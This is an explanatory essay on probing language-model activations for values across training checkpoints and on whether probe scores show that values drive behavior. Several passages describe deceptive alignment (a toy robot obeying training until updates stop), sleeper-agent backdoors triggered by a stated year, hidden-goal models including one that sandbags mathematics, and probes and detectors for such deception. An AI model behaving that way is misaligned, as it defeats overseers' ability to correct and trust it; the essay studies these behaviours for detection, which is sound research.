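# Probing for Values across Training Checkpoints and Testing Whether They Drive Behavior

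## What is inferred when a probe for a value improves during training?

Probing tests what information a neural network carries in its internal states. A researcher records those states while the network processes a set of examples, then trains a small separate classifier, the probe, to predict some property of each example from the recordings alone. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the method to work from 2015 that predicted grammatical and semantic properties of words from word vectors. Safety researchers have since applied it to moral properties, such as whether a sentence describes harm or whether an answer is honest. Some of them repeat the measurement at many points in a network's training and plot the score. A rising score directly shows only that the probe has become better at predicting the property from the network's internal states. Further evidence is needed to conclude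 that the network is acquiring the value or that the value now shapes what it does.

### From a checkpoint to a curve

Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, in many small steps. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one of those steps. Anyone with several checkpoints can run the same text through each and compare the network's internal computations.

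Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, at each layer, a vector of numbers for every token. These vectors are its activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, describe the residual stream as a channel that all layers share. Each layer reads the running vector and adds its own output to it:

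h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

Here ℓ is the layer number. Attention moves information between token positions, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. The vector at any layer is the encoded input plus everything earlier layers have added. Information added by an early layer can stay in the residual stream even if no later layer uses it.

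A direction is a unit vector v in this space, taken to represent a concept. The dot product v·h measures how strongly the concept is present in the activation h. This works only if the network encodes the concept linearly, an assumption Barez and colleagues treat as a useful approximation with known counterexamples. To find such a direction, researchers train a linear probe, w·h + b, by fitting w and b to labelled examples while the network stays fixed. The probe's score is its accuracy or AUROC on held-out examples. AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

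To get a curve, the researcher repeats this procedure at every checkpoint. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) does this for 37 checkpoints of the language model OLMo-2 1B, using pairs like "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". A refit probe is fitted anew at each checkpoint and shows whether any direction separates the two classes there. A frozen probe is fitted at one checkpoint and applied unchanged to the others, which shows whether that particular direction also separates the classes at those checkpoints.

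### Four claims in a row

Spelled out, the inference from a rising curve to an acquired value runs like this:

1. The probe improves from checkpoint to checkpoint.
2. The network has formed a representation of the value.
3. The network uses that representation in computing its output.
4. The representation governs the network's choices across situations.

The improvement also has to be compared with a baseline. Belinkov gives the example of a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. Probes can extract a good deal of information from a network with random weights, and a flexible probe can memorize its training examples. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced a check for memorization, which is to randomize the labels and fit the probe again. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. If accuracy is high but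 selectivity is low, the accuracy reflects the probe's ability to memorize more than it reflects the network. A property therefore counts as decodable when a probe predicts it on held-out data better than a stated baseline does.

Whether a decodable property counts as "a representation of the value" depends on what one means by representation. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, compared how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the word and found four aspects: whether a state carries information, whether that information is useful for the system's goals, whether it is in a usable format, and whether the system actually uses it. Success with a linear probe is evidence of information in a usable format. The loosest standard requires only statistical dependence, so by that standard a person's heart rate represents their excitement. It also doesn't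 settle what a state represents. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one correlates with edges in the image, boundaries between objects and bits of texture, so it could represent any of them.

A probe for harm may likewise be detecting violent verbs or unhappy people, since descriptions of harm tend to contain them. Before concluding that the network represents *harm*, a researcher has to test the probe on harmful acts described in mild words and harmless acts described in violent words. Evidence that the probe transfers to new kinds of material also helps. In *BACH-V* (2026), probes for particular human values scored higher on text about their own value than on text about other values, across abstract descriptions, concrete events and reasoning about decisions. The probes are therefore unlikely to have been detecting only the vocabulary that definitions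 of a value share. These results don't establish whether the model would decide the same way without the representation.

Decoding alone cannot show whether a model uses the information a probe finds. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that a system can have high mutual information (statistical dependence) with a feature of its environment and still contain no state that stands for that feature in its processing. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) offers a demanding definition that requires more than mutual information. A state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behavior related to the feature, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behavior. Yetman's example is a street map of Toronto, which carries information about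 both the streets and the ink available at the printing works, though only the streets make a difference to where the map's owner walks.

Evidence that a network uses a representation has to come from intervention. A researcher changes the activation along the probe's direction and sees whether the output changes. Steering adds to that activation, ablation removes it, and patching replaces it with the activation from another run. The inference requires causal use, meaning that the unedited computation depends on the representation, so that changing it within its normal range changes the output. A probe's score cannot show this because, as Belinkov points out, the researcher trains the probe separately, without using the network's own predictions.

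Even when an intervention succeeds, the network may use a representation of cruelty to answer "was the character cruel?" but not to decide whether to help with a cruel plan. Claiming that the representation governs the network's choices requires evidence from its choices in many situations, including an intervention showing that the representation influences them.

### What a probe for honesty might be reading

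A probe for honesty could pick up at least three things. The first is whether a text is honest, as when a character in a story tells the truth. The second is the model's knowledge about honesty, such as that people disapprove of lying to a friend for money, or which of two answers a human judge would call evasive. The third is the model's own tendency to give the true answer when a false one would serve better. Representing the first two helps a model predict human writing, since stories, court reports and advice columns are full of lies and of people condemning them. A model can learn both without becoming honest itself.

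What the probe picks up depends largely on the labels. If the examples are sentences about other people, the labels don't refer to the model's own conduct, so researchers who care about conduct have to label the model's own outputs. *Telling FIBS* (2026) used eight models trained to have hidden goals, and compared their false denials of those goals with their honest denials of goals they did not have. Because both are denials, wording alone does little to distinguish them. One type of probe reached a median AUROC of about 0.91.

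The exception in that experiment was a model with a hidden goal of underperforming at mathematics, on which the probes scored only 0.63. *Telling FIBS* presents evidence that the model, despite its training, may not have believed that it had the goal in that context. When the model was shown an example of the behavior, the score rose to 0.93. If that explanation is right, the probes were detecting a conflict between the model's answer and its information about itself, and they could miss a trained tendency that involves no such conflict.

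Probes of this kind also produce false positives on non-deceptive responses, as Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) report in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. They find that the choice of instructions used to build the probe accounts for 70.6% of the variance in its performance, and they take this to mean that the instructions capture an intent to deceive rather than particular content. Such an intent would be closer to conduct than a property of the text is, but an intent that appears when an instruction calls for it is still not a standing tendency to deceive.

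Philosophers distinguish mental states that aim to fit the world, such as beliefs, from those that aim to make the world fit them, such as desires. Yetman restricts his definition of representation to the belief-like kind, so even a state that meets all of his conditions might only be knowledge of a value.

### Modelling an objective and internalizing it

Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave the distinction its standard form for machine learning in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They consider a case where training selects a network for its score on a base objective, and the network itself becomes an optimizer that searches for actions that do well by its own objective. Training can bring information about the base objective into such a network in two ways. Under internalization, training adjusts the network's own objective until it matches the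 base objective. Under modelling, the base objective becomes part of the network's model of the world, and the network's own objective may remain different.

Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a robot on a three-by-three grid. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. There are five episodes, and only the first two can change its weights. If it goes to B in the first episode, training will modify it to seek A, and it will have reached B only once. If it goes to A twice and then switches, it reaches B three times. A robot that models its situation well enough therefore does what training rewards until training ends, which they call deceptive alignment.

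A probe for "the rewarded corner is A" can succeed equally well on this robot and on one that has internalized the objective, because both need the information to find the right corner. Ablation does not obviously distinguish them either, since erasing the information during the first two episodes may stop both from finding A. The robots behave differently in the third episode, when going to A no longer protects the first robot's objective. In an intermediate case, the system's objective comes to point to its own model of the base objective, so one representation serves as both knowledge and goal.

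All this was theory in 2019, and Hubinger and colleagues called their analysis of which outcome training would produce speculative. The analysis also assumes that the model is a learned optimizer, which may not be true of a given language model. The simpler distinction between knowing what people value and tending to act on it doesn't require that assumption. Researchers have since deliberately built models with a split between ordinary and hidden behavior. The "sleeper agents" of 2024 behave normally when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and switch to a harmful policy when it gives 2024. They show that training can produce such a split, but not that ordinary training does.

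To work out which training data produced a goal, or which checkpoint to return to, a developer needs to know when the goal itself formed. Hubinger and colleagues give reasons to expect a system to model the base objective before adopting it as its own. The system may infer the base objective faster than small weight updates can change the system's own objective, and simpler proxy objectives may form before the intended one because they depend on less other machinery. Once the system acts on its model of the base objective, training puts less pressure on its own objective, and a wrong one may persist. A probe curve could then rise when the system starts to model the base objective, and a researcher who took the rise for the arrival of the goal would date the goal too early, or date one that never formed. The opposite error is also possible, since a linear probe can miss a goal that the network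 encodes in some other form.

### Dispositions

A disposition here means a stable tendency to choose in a certain way across many situations, including ones where other considerations favor a different choice. If p(s) is the probability that a model picks the honest option in situation s, then saying the model is disposed to honesty is a claim about p(s) over a wide range of situations. The informative situations are those where being honest means giving up something else. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) makes the stronger claim that a value priority, being a relative ordering, becomes observable only when competing values force a trade-off.

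The definition uses probabilities because models are not consistent. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) defines a model's values as a latent and stable preference structure, but treats their expression as a distribution, since the same model can express opposing views when the wording changes slightly. *EigenBench* (2025) ran five language models under five personas each, and attributed 79% of the variance in their trust scores to the persona and 21% to the underlying model. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) likewise found that measured tendencies closely followed the level requested in the prompt, with correlations of 0.9 or more for most pairs of model and trait. The underlying model therefore has some influence that persists across prompts, but a tendency measured under a single prompt may be mostly due to that prompt.

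Measuring p(s) is therefore laborious. The UK AI Security Institute's *Propensity Inference* (2026) varied 12 features of the situation, including a threat of replacement and a conflict between the model's goals and those of humans, and fitted regressions to more than 600,000 samples from 23 models. Questionnaires take less work but are a poor substitute. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025), which uses "probing" in the unrelated sense of asking a model questions, found that the values measured this way correlate only weakly with the model's preferences among actions.

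Not everyone would accept a purely behavioral definition. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that the same outputs can come from different dispositions, and requires that behavior arise from represented reasons that persist through surface changes. The behavioral definition has a practical advantage here because it lets a researcher establish the tendency first and then test separately which internal representation, if any single one, produces it.

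### Monitoring and locating

A probe curve can still be useful. Barez and colleagues consider probing suitable for detecting information, comparing layers, early triage and generating hypotheses for causal tests, but not for judging whether a model is aligned. A monitor can work through correlation alone. In 2024, researchers built a detector for a sleeper agent using short exchanges in which the model answered yes or no to whether it was doing something dangerous. The detector was the difference between the model's average activations on the "yes" exchanges and on the "no" exchanges. It identified the triggered behavior with an AUROC above 0.99, although the fitting examples contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behavior.

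A curve also narrows the search for causes by showing the layers and the stretch of training where information about a value becomes linearly readable, which are sensible places to start intervening. For monitoring, Natarajan and colleagues advise organizations to define the threat first and then choose a probe to suit it. They gained only 0.032 in AUROC from a single general-purpose deception probe, compared with 0.108 when they matched probes to types of deception after the fact.

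## Why does probe accuracy rise from checkpoint to checkpoint?

A probe's score depends on the dataset and the fitting procedure as well as on the network. Once a network can tell common words apart, a probe for harm can score well by using those differences, whether or not the network has any tendency to avoid harm.

Researchers first met this problem when probing for grammar. According to *Subspace Chronicles* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues, 2023), Naomi Saphra and Adam Lopez found in 2019 that a language model learned parts of speech earlier in training than topics. Probing studies of two other models in 2020 and 2021 found that scores rose faster for syntax than for world knowledge or reasoning. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues then probed 58 checkpoints of BERT, an older language model, in each of five training runs. Scores on their nine tasks mostly rose between steps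 1,000 and 10,000 of 2 million. Yet at step 0, when the weights were still random, probes reached F1 scores (a combined measure of precision and recall) above 60% on tasks such as labelling parts of speech. A random network still gives each word its own vector, and a probe can memorize the label that goes with each vector.

### Moral words and moral sentences

Reblitz-Richardson's study of OLMo-2 1B shows how much of the rise in probe accuracy for a moral property can come from vocabulary. The study covers 37 checkpoints, spaced 1,000 steps apart from step 0 to step 36,000. At each checkpoint, Reblitz-Richardson averages the activations over all the tokens of a sentence and fits a new linear probe at each of the model's 16 layers. The main dataset has 240 pairs of sentences that differ in one morally loaded word. Accuracy, averaged over the layers, rises from 59% at step 0 to about 95% by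 step 4,000 and stays there.

Three other datasets help show what the probe had picked up. Sentiment pairs swap one adjective, and syntax pairs contain an error in word order or agreement. The 200 "compositional" moral pairs keep the verb and change only one or two mild words, so the moral difference depends on the combination, as in lying to one's parents to protect a brother or to humiliate him. The onset in the table is the first checkpoint at which accuracy, averaged over the layers, reaches 0.70. The "words alone" column gives the accuracy of a classifier that uses only which words a sentence contains, without their order or any data from the network.

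| Dataset | Words alone | Onset (step) | Probe accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral words | 0.86 | 1,000 | 0.96 |
| Sentiment | 0.80 | 2,000 | 0.98 |
| Compositional moral pairs | 0.63 | 5,000 | 0.77 |
| Syntax | 0.59 | 6,000 | 0.77 |

Onset comes earlier for datasets that are easier for the word classifier. Reblitz-Richardson therefore treats the order of the onsets as describing how accessible the vocabulary is, and does not use it to argue that the model represents moral meaning. The order of the last two onsets is also uncertain, because the compositional probe crossed the threshold at steps 4,000, 4,000, 7,000 and 7,000 across four random splits of the data, and the syntax probe ran on only one split.

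A transfer test gives evidence that the probe detects more than vocabulary. Each compositional pair follows one of four constructions, in which the moral difference lies in the motive, the target, the consequence or the roles of the people involved. Reblitz-Richardson trains a probe on three constructions and tests it on the fourth, which shares almost no contrasting words with the others. In the final model, the probe scores 0.848 on average, compared with 0.598 for a word-only classifier. At the early checkpoints, transfer accuracy rises from 0.55 at step 0 to 0.78 at step 5,000 and about 0.82 at step 9,000, then levels off.

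This comparison has a weakness, because a probe could beat the word-only classifier just by detecting unpleasant words. A trained network's activations can reflect that "humiliate" and "hurt" are both unpleasant, while the classifier treats them as unrelated. The pairs about targets count against this explanation, because their moral sentence can contain the less pleasant word, as with giving bread to a hungry stranger instead of a wealthy one, and transfer was still at least 0.80 on every construction. So the network probably combines words into something close to moral meaning, though that ability could serve only to predict human writing.

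### What an untrained network already scores

In a technical report on the forum LessWrong, Maruyama and Pace probed for harmfulness at 39 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, a larger model from the same open family, from random initialization to the finished chat model. They used harmful requests in seven categories, such as violence and privacy violation, and harmless requests from a general instruction dataset. Their probe at each checkpoint was the difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless requests.

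The probe's AUROC was already about 0.9 near initialization. A network with random weights has no concept of harm, so the score must come from the text itself. Maruyama and Pace suspected a small set of telltale words, so they had a language model rewrite the test requests in different vocabulary. Early scores for some categories fell to between 0.6 and 0.8, but scores for violence and privacy stayed near the maximum even at initialization, so some other cue was still available.

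They then tested the probe out of distribution, on requests from different datasets than those used to build it. Some early checkpoints still scored high. The curve came closest to a steady rise from near chance when each harmless request was a copy of a harmful one, with the harmful content replaced and the sentence structure intact. (An earlier draft by Maruyama and Pace puts the untrained network at roughly 0.5 to 0.7 on these matched pairs.) When the harmless copies were also rephrased, early scores were high again. The probe could apparently separate the two classes by sentence form alone.

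A step-0 baseline shows how much of a probe's score comes from the text and the probe itself, rather than from anything the network learned. It doesn't catch shortcuts that become easier to exploit as the network learns. A classifier with no network gets 0.86 on the sentences Reblitz-Richardson used to probe for moral words, yet the probe's gain of 36 percentage points over step 0 looks like a large effect of training. Catching that kind of shortcut requires out-of-distribution tests, and those tests also require the step-0 baseline. Without it, Maruyama and Pace could not have told that some of their new datasets still contained cues.

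A probe for truthfulness on a dataset about cities, however, started with lower accuracy, which rose during pretraining. Maruyama and Pace think differences between the datasets explain this contrast better than any difference between the two concepts. They had no out-of-distribution test for truthfulness.

### Control tasks

The random-label check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tests for memorization by the probe. Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech label and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. The network cannot have learned these random labels, so a probe can succeed only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label.

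On ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, a difference, called selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. The two probes were almost equally accurate on real parts of speech, but the second could have memorized most of its answers.

Selectivity can also reveal an effect of training that barely shows in accuracy. Probes reached 96.6% accuracy on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network that received the same word vectors, but selectivity was 31.4 on the trained layer and 20.6 on the untrained network. Word identity was harder to recover from the trained layer, so probes there must have relied more on something the layer had learned.

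*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task gives "love" a single label, although the word can be a noun or a verb, so the ideal solution is pure memorization and the task hardly resembles language. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes an alternative to accuracy. As Müller-Eberstein and colleagues apply it, the measure counts the bits needed to send the labels to someone who has the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe. Labels that follow a regular pattern in the activations take fewer bits. In the BERT runs, the number of bits needed for part-of-speech labels kept falling after F1 had levelled off.

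A control should test for the specific shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes states along a model's written reasoning. A state's position already helps predict its label, so one control shuffles labels only among states at the same position. On average, the real probes' AUROC was higher than this control's by 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another, so they detect more than position. For moral sentence pairs, a comparable control would tie random labels to the words that differ within a pair.

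Subtracting control-task scores changes the level of a training curve more than its shape. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, measured selectivity (the probe's score minus its control score) for 12 linguistic properties at 19 checkpoints of two Pythia models. Control scores changed very little during training, so for many properties subtracting them moved the curve up or down without changing its shape. For two properties of grammatical structure, selectivity rose steadily but was negative at every checkpoint, meaning that random labels tied to words were always easier to decode than the real ones. A researcher who looked only at the slope would still conclude that the network was learning these properties.

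Wang and colleagues note that nobody has independently validated the assumption that changes in probe scores track what a model learns. They could compare the two directly for subject–verb agreement in the smaller model. The probe, which predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural, improved fastest around step 300, but the model's preference for grammatical sentences improved fastest around step 1,400. Guessing from only the last word before the verb was right 84.7% of the time, so the probe could have reached much of its eventual 93% accuracy without using the sentence's grammatical structure.

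### Tighter clusters and larger activations

Training also rearranges the activations as a whole, which can raise a score without any change specific to the concept. Suppose that the activations of harmful and harmless requests, projected onto the probe's direction, form two bell curves whose means lie a distance d apart and whose standard deviation is s. Then

AUROC = Φ(d / (s√2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If d equals s, AUROC is 0.76. If s then halves while d stays the same, AUROC rises to 0.92, although the average difference between the two kinds of request has not grown at all.

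Maruyama and Pace found that the variance of activations within each class fell by several orders of magnitude during training, along nearly the same path for every category of harm and for the harmless requests. They suggest that part of the AUROC at later checkpoints reflects this general tightening. Tightening raises AUROC only where the spread shrinks faster than the distance between the classes, since AUROC doesn't change if both shrink in proportion.

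Near the ceiling, accuracy has the opposite problem and stops responding to changes in the network. Reblitz-Richardson's remedy is a measure called fragility, which adds random noise to the test activations until the probe fails. For a layer ℓ with probe f(ℓ), the critical noise is

σ*(ℓ) = min { σ ∈ S : A(f(ℓ), h(ℓ) + ε) < τ }, with ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

Here A is the probe's accuracy, τ is a threshold of 0.6, and S is a list of noise levels from 0.1 to 10, later extended to 100. A low σ* means that a little noise pushes accuracy below the threshold.

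In raw units, average critical noise fell from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000 while accuracy stayed flat, and late layers tolerated up to 15 times as much noise as early ones. Reblitz-Richardson then found that activation size confounded these results. Activations are about eight times larger in late layers than in early ones, so the same amount of noise disturbs them much less. Once each layer's activations were rescaled to the same typical size, the ratio between late and early layers fell to about 2. Average critical noise then stayed nearly flat after step 4,000, going from 13.8 to 15.0, so most of the change that accuracy had missed was a change in activation scale.

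A smaller result remained after the correction. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned copies of the step-1,000 checkpoint on three texts, and the copies' probe accuracies ended within one percentage point of each other. But the copy trained on flat statements like "Stealing is wrong" had a rescaled critical noise of 1.37, compared with 1.75 and 1.87 for the two trained on ordinary prose. The 95% interval for the difference between this copy and the one trained on fables and fairy tales runs from 0.01 to 0.91, barely excluding zero.

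Fragility still measures how well a probe can read information from the activations. If a test example lies on the correct side of a linear probe's boundary at distance m, the probe still classifies it correctly under Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ with probability Φ(m/σ). This calculation uses the probe, the labels and the activations at one layer, but not the later layers or the model's output, so it cannot show whether the model uses the information.

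An appendix to the study applies causal tracing, which intervenes on a layer's activations and measures the effect on the model's output, to three checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B. The average effect grew from 0.01 at step 0 to 7.95 at the last checkpoint. The effect at that checkpoint was strongest at layer 0, while the probe did best at layer 10. Reblitz-Richardson calls this an uncontrolled, exploratory observation, because the best probing layer varies with the random seed and the study doesn't test whether the effect is specific to moral content. Intervening on any content might well have a larger effect in a trained network than in a random one.

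### Frozen and refit probes

Most of these curves come from probes refit at each checkpoint, and the direction such a probe finds can change a lot while its score stays the same. In Maruyama and Pace's study, directions for harmfulness were similar within early pretraining, late pretraining and the fine-tuned models, but much less similar between these stages. The largest shift came with the first round of fine-tuning, and a flat accuracy curve from refit probes would not show it.

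Maruyama and Pace also used frozen probes, taking harmfulness directions from several checkpoints and applying each to all the others. Directions from steps 1,000 and 10,000 worked throughout pretraining but got worse after fine-tuning. Directions from about step 80,000 onward also worked on the fine-tuned models, and directions from the fine-tuned models worked on pretraining checkpoints as early as about step 80,000. The direction that separates harmful requests in the chat model was already usable in the middle of pretraining, long before fine-tuning turned the model into an assistant. This is some evidence against using the probe to date when the chat model's conduct emerged.

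Results from frozen probes can also be misleading. The direction from the untrained network cannot have captured a concept of harm, yet its AUROC was low at early checkpoints and high at later ones. Maruyama and Pace attribute this rise to word cues that a crude direction can pick up once the activations are better organized. A probe frozen at the final checkpoint and applied to earlier ones also tends to show accuracy rising over training, whatever it detects, because checkpoints closer together in training have more similar directions.

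The two kinds of probe are most useful together. If a frozen probe fails at a checkpoint where a refit probe succeeds, the information is still linearly encoded, but along a different direction. If both fail, the network may have lost the information or may encode it nonlinearly.

### Choosing the layer

Testing a probe on every layer and reporting the best test score overstates the probe's accuracy. Reblitz-Richardson trains separate probes for six areas of morality, such as care and fairness. The appendix reports the best layer's accuracy on 16 test sentences, which ranges from 62.5% to 75% at step 0. If probes on 16 layers performed at chance, independently of one another, the best would get at least 11 of the 16 sentences right (69%) about five times in six. Real layers share a residual stream and their probes make many of the same mistakes, so the inflation is smaller, but it is hard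 to rule out with so few sentences.

This inflation is largest where scores are near chance, so it often makes a rise look smaller than it was. It can also create a rise if scores become more variable during training. Maruyama and Pace built their harmfulness direction 20 times with randomly swapped labels. The mean AUROC stayed at chance (0.512), but the spread between runs grew substantially at later checkpoints. Keeping the best of several such runs at each checkpoint would produce a rising curve even though the labels were random.

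Choosing the layer on separate validation data avoids this, as does averaging over all layers, as Reblitz-Richardson did for the main curves. Maruyama and Pace used layer 15 for every checkpoint because it gave the highest AUROC in the finished chat model. This avoids a new search at each checkpoint but favors later checkpoints, since the most readable layer can move during training. In OLMo-2 1B, it settled in layers 8 to 10 only after the compositional moral information had appeared.

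## How can a probe read something the network does not use?

A network can carry information that none of its later computations depend on, and a probe can read that information as easily as any other. Two numbers are enough to show this. Suppose a model's activation at one layer is a pair (a, b), and each request has a value label y, which is +1 if the request is harmful and −1 if it is harmless. The model computes

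a = k·y + ε, with ε ~ N(0, 1)

output logit = 2b

where b is independent of the label, and the model refuses when the logit is positive. Let k be 0, 1 and 2 at three successive checkpoints. The best probe ignores b and guesses the label from the sign of a, so its accuracy is Φ(k), the cumulative normal distribution at k.

| k | Probe accuracy | Change in logit if a rises by 1 | Change in logit if b rises by 1 |
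|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 84% | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 98% | 0 | 2 |

This curve would pass the usual checks for memorization because it starts at chance, and a probe trained on random labels would stay at chance throughout. The activation a does carry the label. But the output doesn't depend on a at any checkpoint, so steering, ablating or patching a can't change what the model does.

If the output logit is 2b + 3a instead, the label influences whether the model refuses at the second and third checkpoints. The activations don't change, so the probe's accuracy at each checkpoint is the same as before, and no probe on this layer could tell the two models apart.

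### Where unused information comes from

In real networks, information that the model ignores can come from earlier training. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They made a version of the training data in which every main verb was in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. Probes on one network trained on this version still predicted the tense of new sentences with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for the same kind of network trained on an equally large sample of ordinary data.

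Much of that information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been trained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, accuracy for tense in one comparison fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. A chat model could similarly retain information about harm from pretraining, whether or not fine-tuning makes use of it.

A finished computation can also leave information in the residual stream. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small transformers to close nested brackets. To choose the right closing bracket, the model only has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. Probes could also decode how deeply the brackets were nested, and on the harder versions of the task, predicted and true depth had a correlation of about 0.67. Ablating the depth directions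 in those versions did not reduce accuracy. Blocking the model's attention to the correct opening bracket cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for a random bracket.

In further tests, Sharma and colleagues found that the decoded directions help compute where the attention goes, so we can't conclude that these models never use depth. The ablation shows only that the model can do without the directions at the point where the researchers removed them.

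Readability and influence can also peak at different layers. In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, Okamoto and Sarti (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B discuss research plans with partners at four levels of expertise, from high-school student to professor. The partners never stated their credentials. A probe for the partner's level was most accurate at layer 8 of 80, at 79% compared with 25% for guessing, and fell to near chance by layer 40. The researchers then took the difference between the activations from two dialogues and added it to one of them, one layer at a time. They measured how much of the difference reached the last layer, on a scale from 0 to 1, and found 0.01 when they added it at layer 8 and 0.86 at layer 36.

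That scale is awkward because it relies on a probe at the last layer, where the partner's expertise is hard to decode, and because a change made late passes through fewer layers. The effect on the model's predictions is firmer evidence. Late changes replaced about one in three of the five most probable next tokens, while changes at layer 8 replaced almost none. The study covers one model and only 28 dialogues. Sometimes probe results give no indication of where to intervene. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that a probe on the image-and-text model Chameleon-7B was saturated at every layer, although intervention had its largest effect at layer 5.

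### Why a regression probe favors quiet directions

Even when a network uses the information, a probe's direction can point away from the part of the activation the network relies on. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) derives this for regression probes, which predict a number instead of a class.

They describe the activations by their principal directions, a set of perpendicular directions along which the activations are uncorrelated with one another. Because of this, the fit splits into a separate problem for each direction. Take one direction v, and subtract the averages from all the data. Let z_j be the position of example j along v, f_j the target for that example, and n the number of examples. The probe's weight w on this direction minimizes

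Σ (w·z_j − f_j)² + λw²

The term λw² penalizes large weights. With λ = 0 this is ordinary least squares, and with λ above 0 it is ridge regression. Setting the derivative to zero gives

w = Σ z_j f_j / (Σ z_j² + λ) = cov(v, f) / (σ_v² + λ/n)

where cov(v, f) is the covariance between the position along v and the target, and σ_v² is the variance along v. Without a penalty, the weight is the covariance divided by the variance.

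Now suppose that v has nothing to do with the target. In a finite sample the covariance will still not be exactly zero. Its typical size is σ_v σ_f / √n, where σ_f is the standard deviation of the target, so the typical weight without a penalty is

|w| ≈ σ_f / (σ_v √n)

This grows without limit as σ_v shrinks, but under ridge regression the weight is at most about σ_v σ_f √n / λ, which goes to zero as σ_v does.

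For example, a linear probe might be fitted without regularization to 10,000 examples of a target with standard deviation 1. The network uses a direction that has standard deviation 2 and correlation 0.5 with the target. Its covariance with the target is 1 and its variance is 4, so the probe gives it a weight of 0.25. A second direction has standard deviation 0.01 and, by chance, correlation 0.01 with the target. Its covariance and variance are both 0.0001, so its weight is 1. The probe therefore points 76° away from the direction the network uses. With a ridge penalty of λ/n = 0.1, the weights become 0.244 and 0.001, and the angle falls below 1°.

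The unpenalized probe still predicts well because the quiet direction hardly varies. A direction's typical effect on the prediction is its weight times its spread, which is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 for the used direction and 1 × 0.01 = 0.01 for the quiet one. But steering along the probe's direction pushes the activation mainly along the quiet direction, because the direction of steering depends only on the weights.

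### Two tests of the derivation

Emneby and colleagues tested this on two networks. In each, they compared an unpenalized probe, a ridge probe and a direction found by distributed alignment search (DAS), which optimizes the direction for the effect of intervening on it.

The first network is a four-layer transformer that predicts sequences from a process with three hidden states. The best prediction depends only on the probability of each state given the symbols so far, so the researchers know what the output should be after any change to those probabilities. The second is Llama-2-7B, where the probe predicts a person's year of birth from the activation at the end of their name. The researchers intervened by replacing the activation's component along the probe's direction with the component from another person's name, then checked whether the predicted decade of birth changed to the other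 person's. In the table, both losses are mean squared errors, so lower is better.

| Network | Direction | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Unpenalized probe | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 89.8° |
| Small transformer | Ridge probe | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 28.9° |
| Small transformer | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Unpenalized probe | 0.067 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
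| Llama-2-7B | Ridge probe | 0.251 | 7.07 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.689 | 6.42 | 0° |

In both networks, the probe with the lowest probe loss was useless for intervention. In Llama-2-7B, its intervention loss was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. Of that model's 4,096 principal directions, 3,976 had a covariance with birth year within three standard errors of zero, so an unpenalized probe can amplify a lot of noise. A combination of inert directions might still have had an effect, so Emneby and colleagues ran DAS within the 100 directions that carried the most weight, but they found nothing that changed the output.

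Ordinary testing on held-out data would have exposed the bad probe in Llama-2-7B. Its loss was 0.05 on the training examples and 0.38 on new ones, while the ridge probe's barely changed, from 0.27 to 0.28. In the small transformer, held-out testing would have favored the inert probe, with a loss of 0.00043 against 0.0049. But 91.5% of that probe's squared weight lay on a single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸. Variance that small is probably rounding error, so this case may reflect careless fitting more than a general property of networks. The Llama result is more relevant to probes for values, though it comes from one model and one property.

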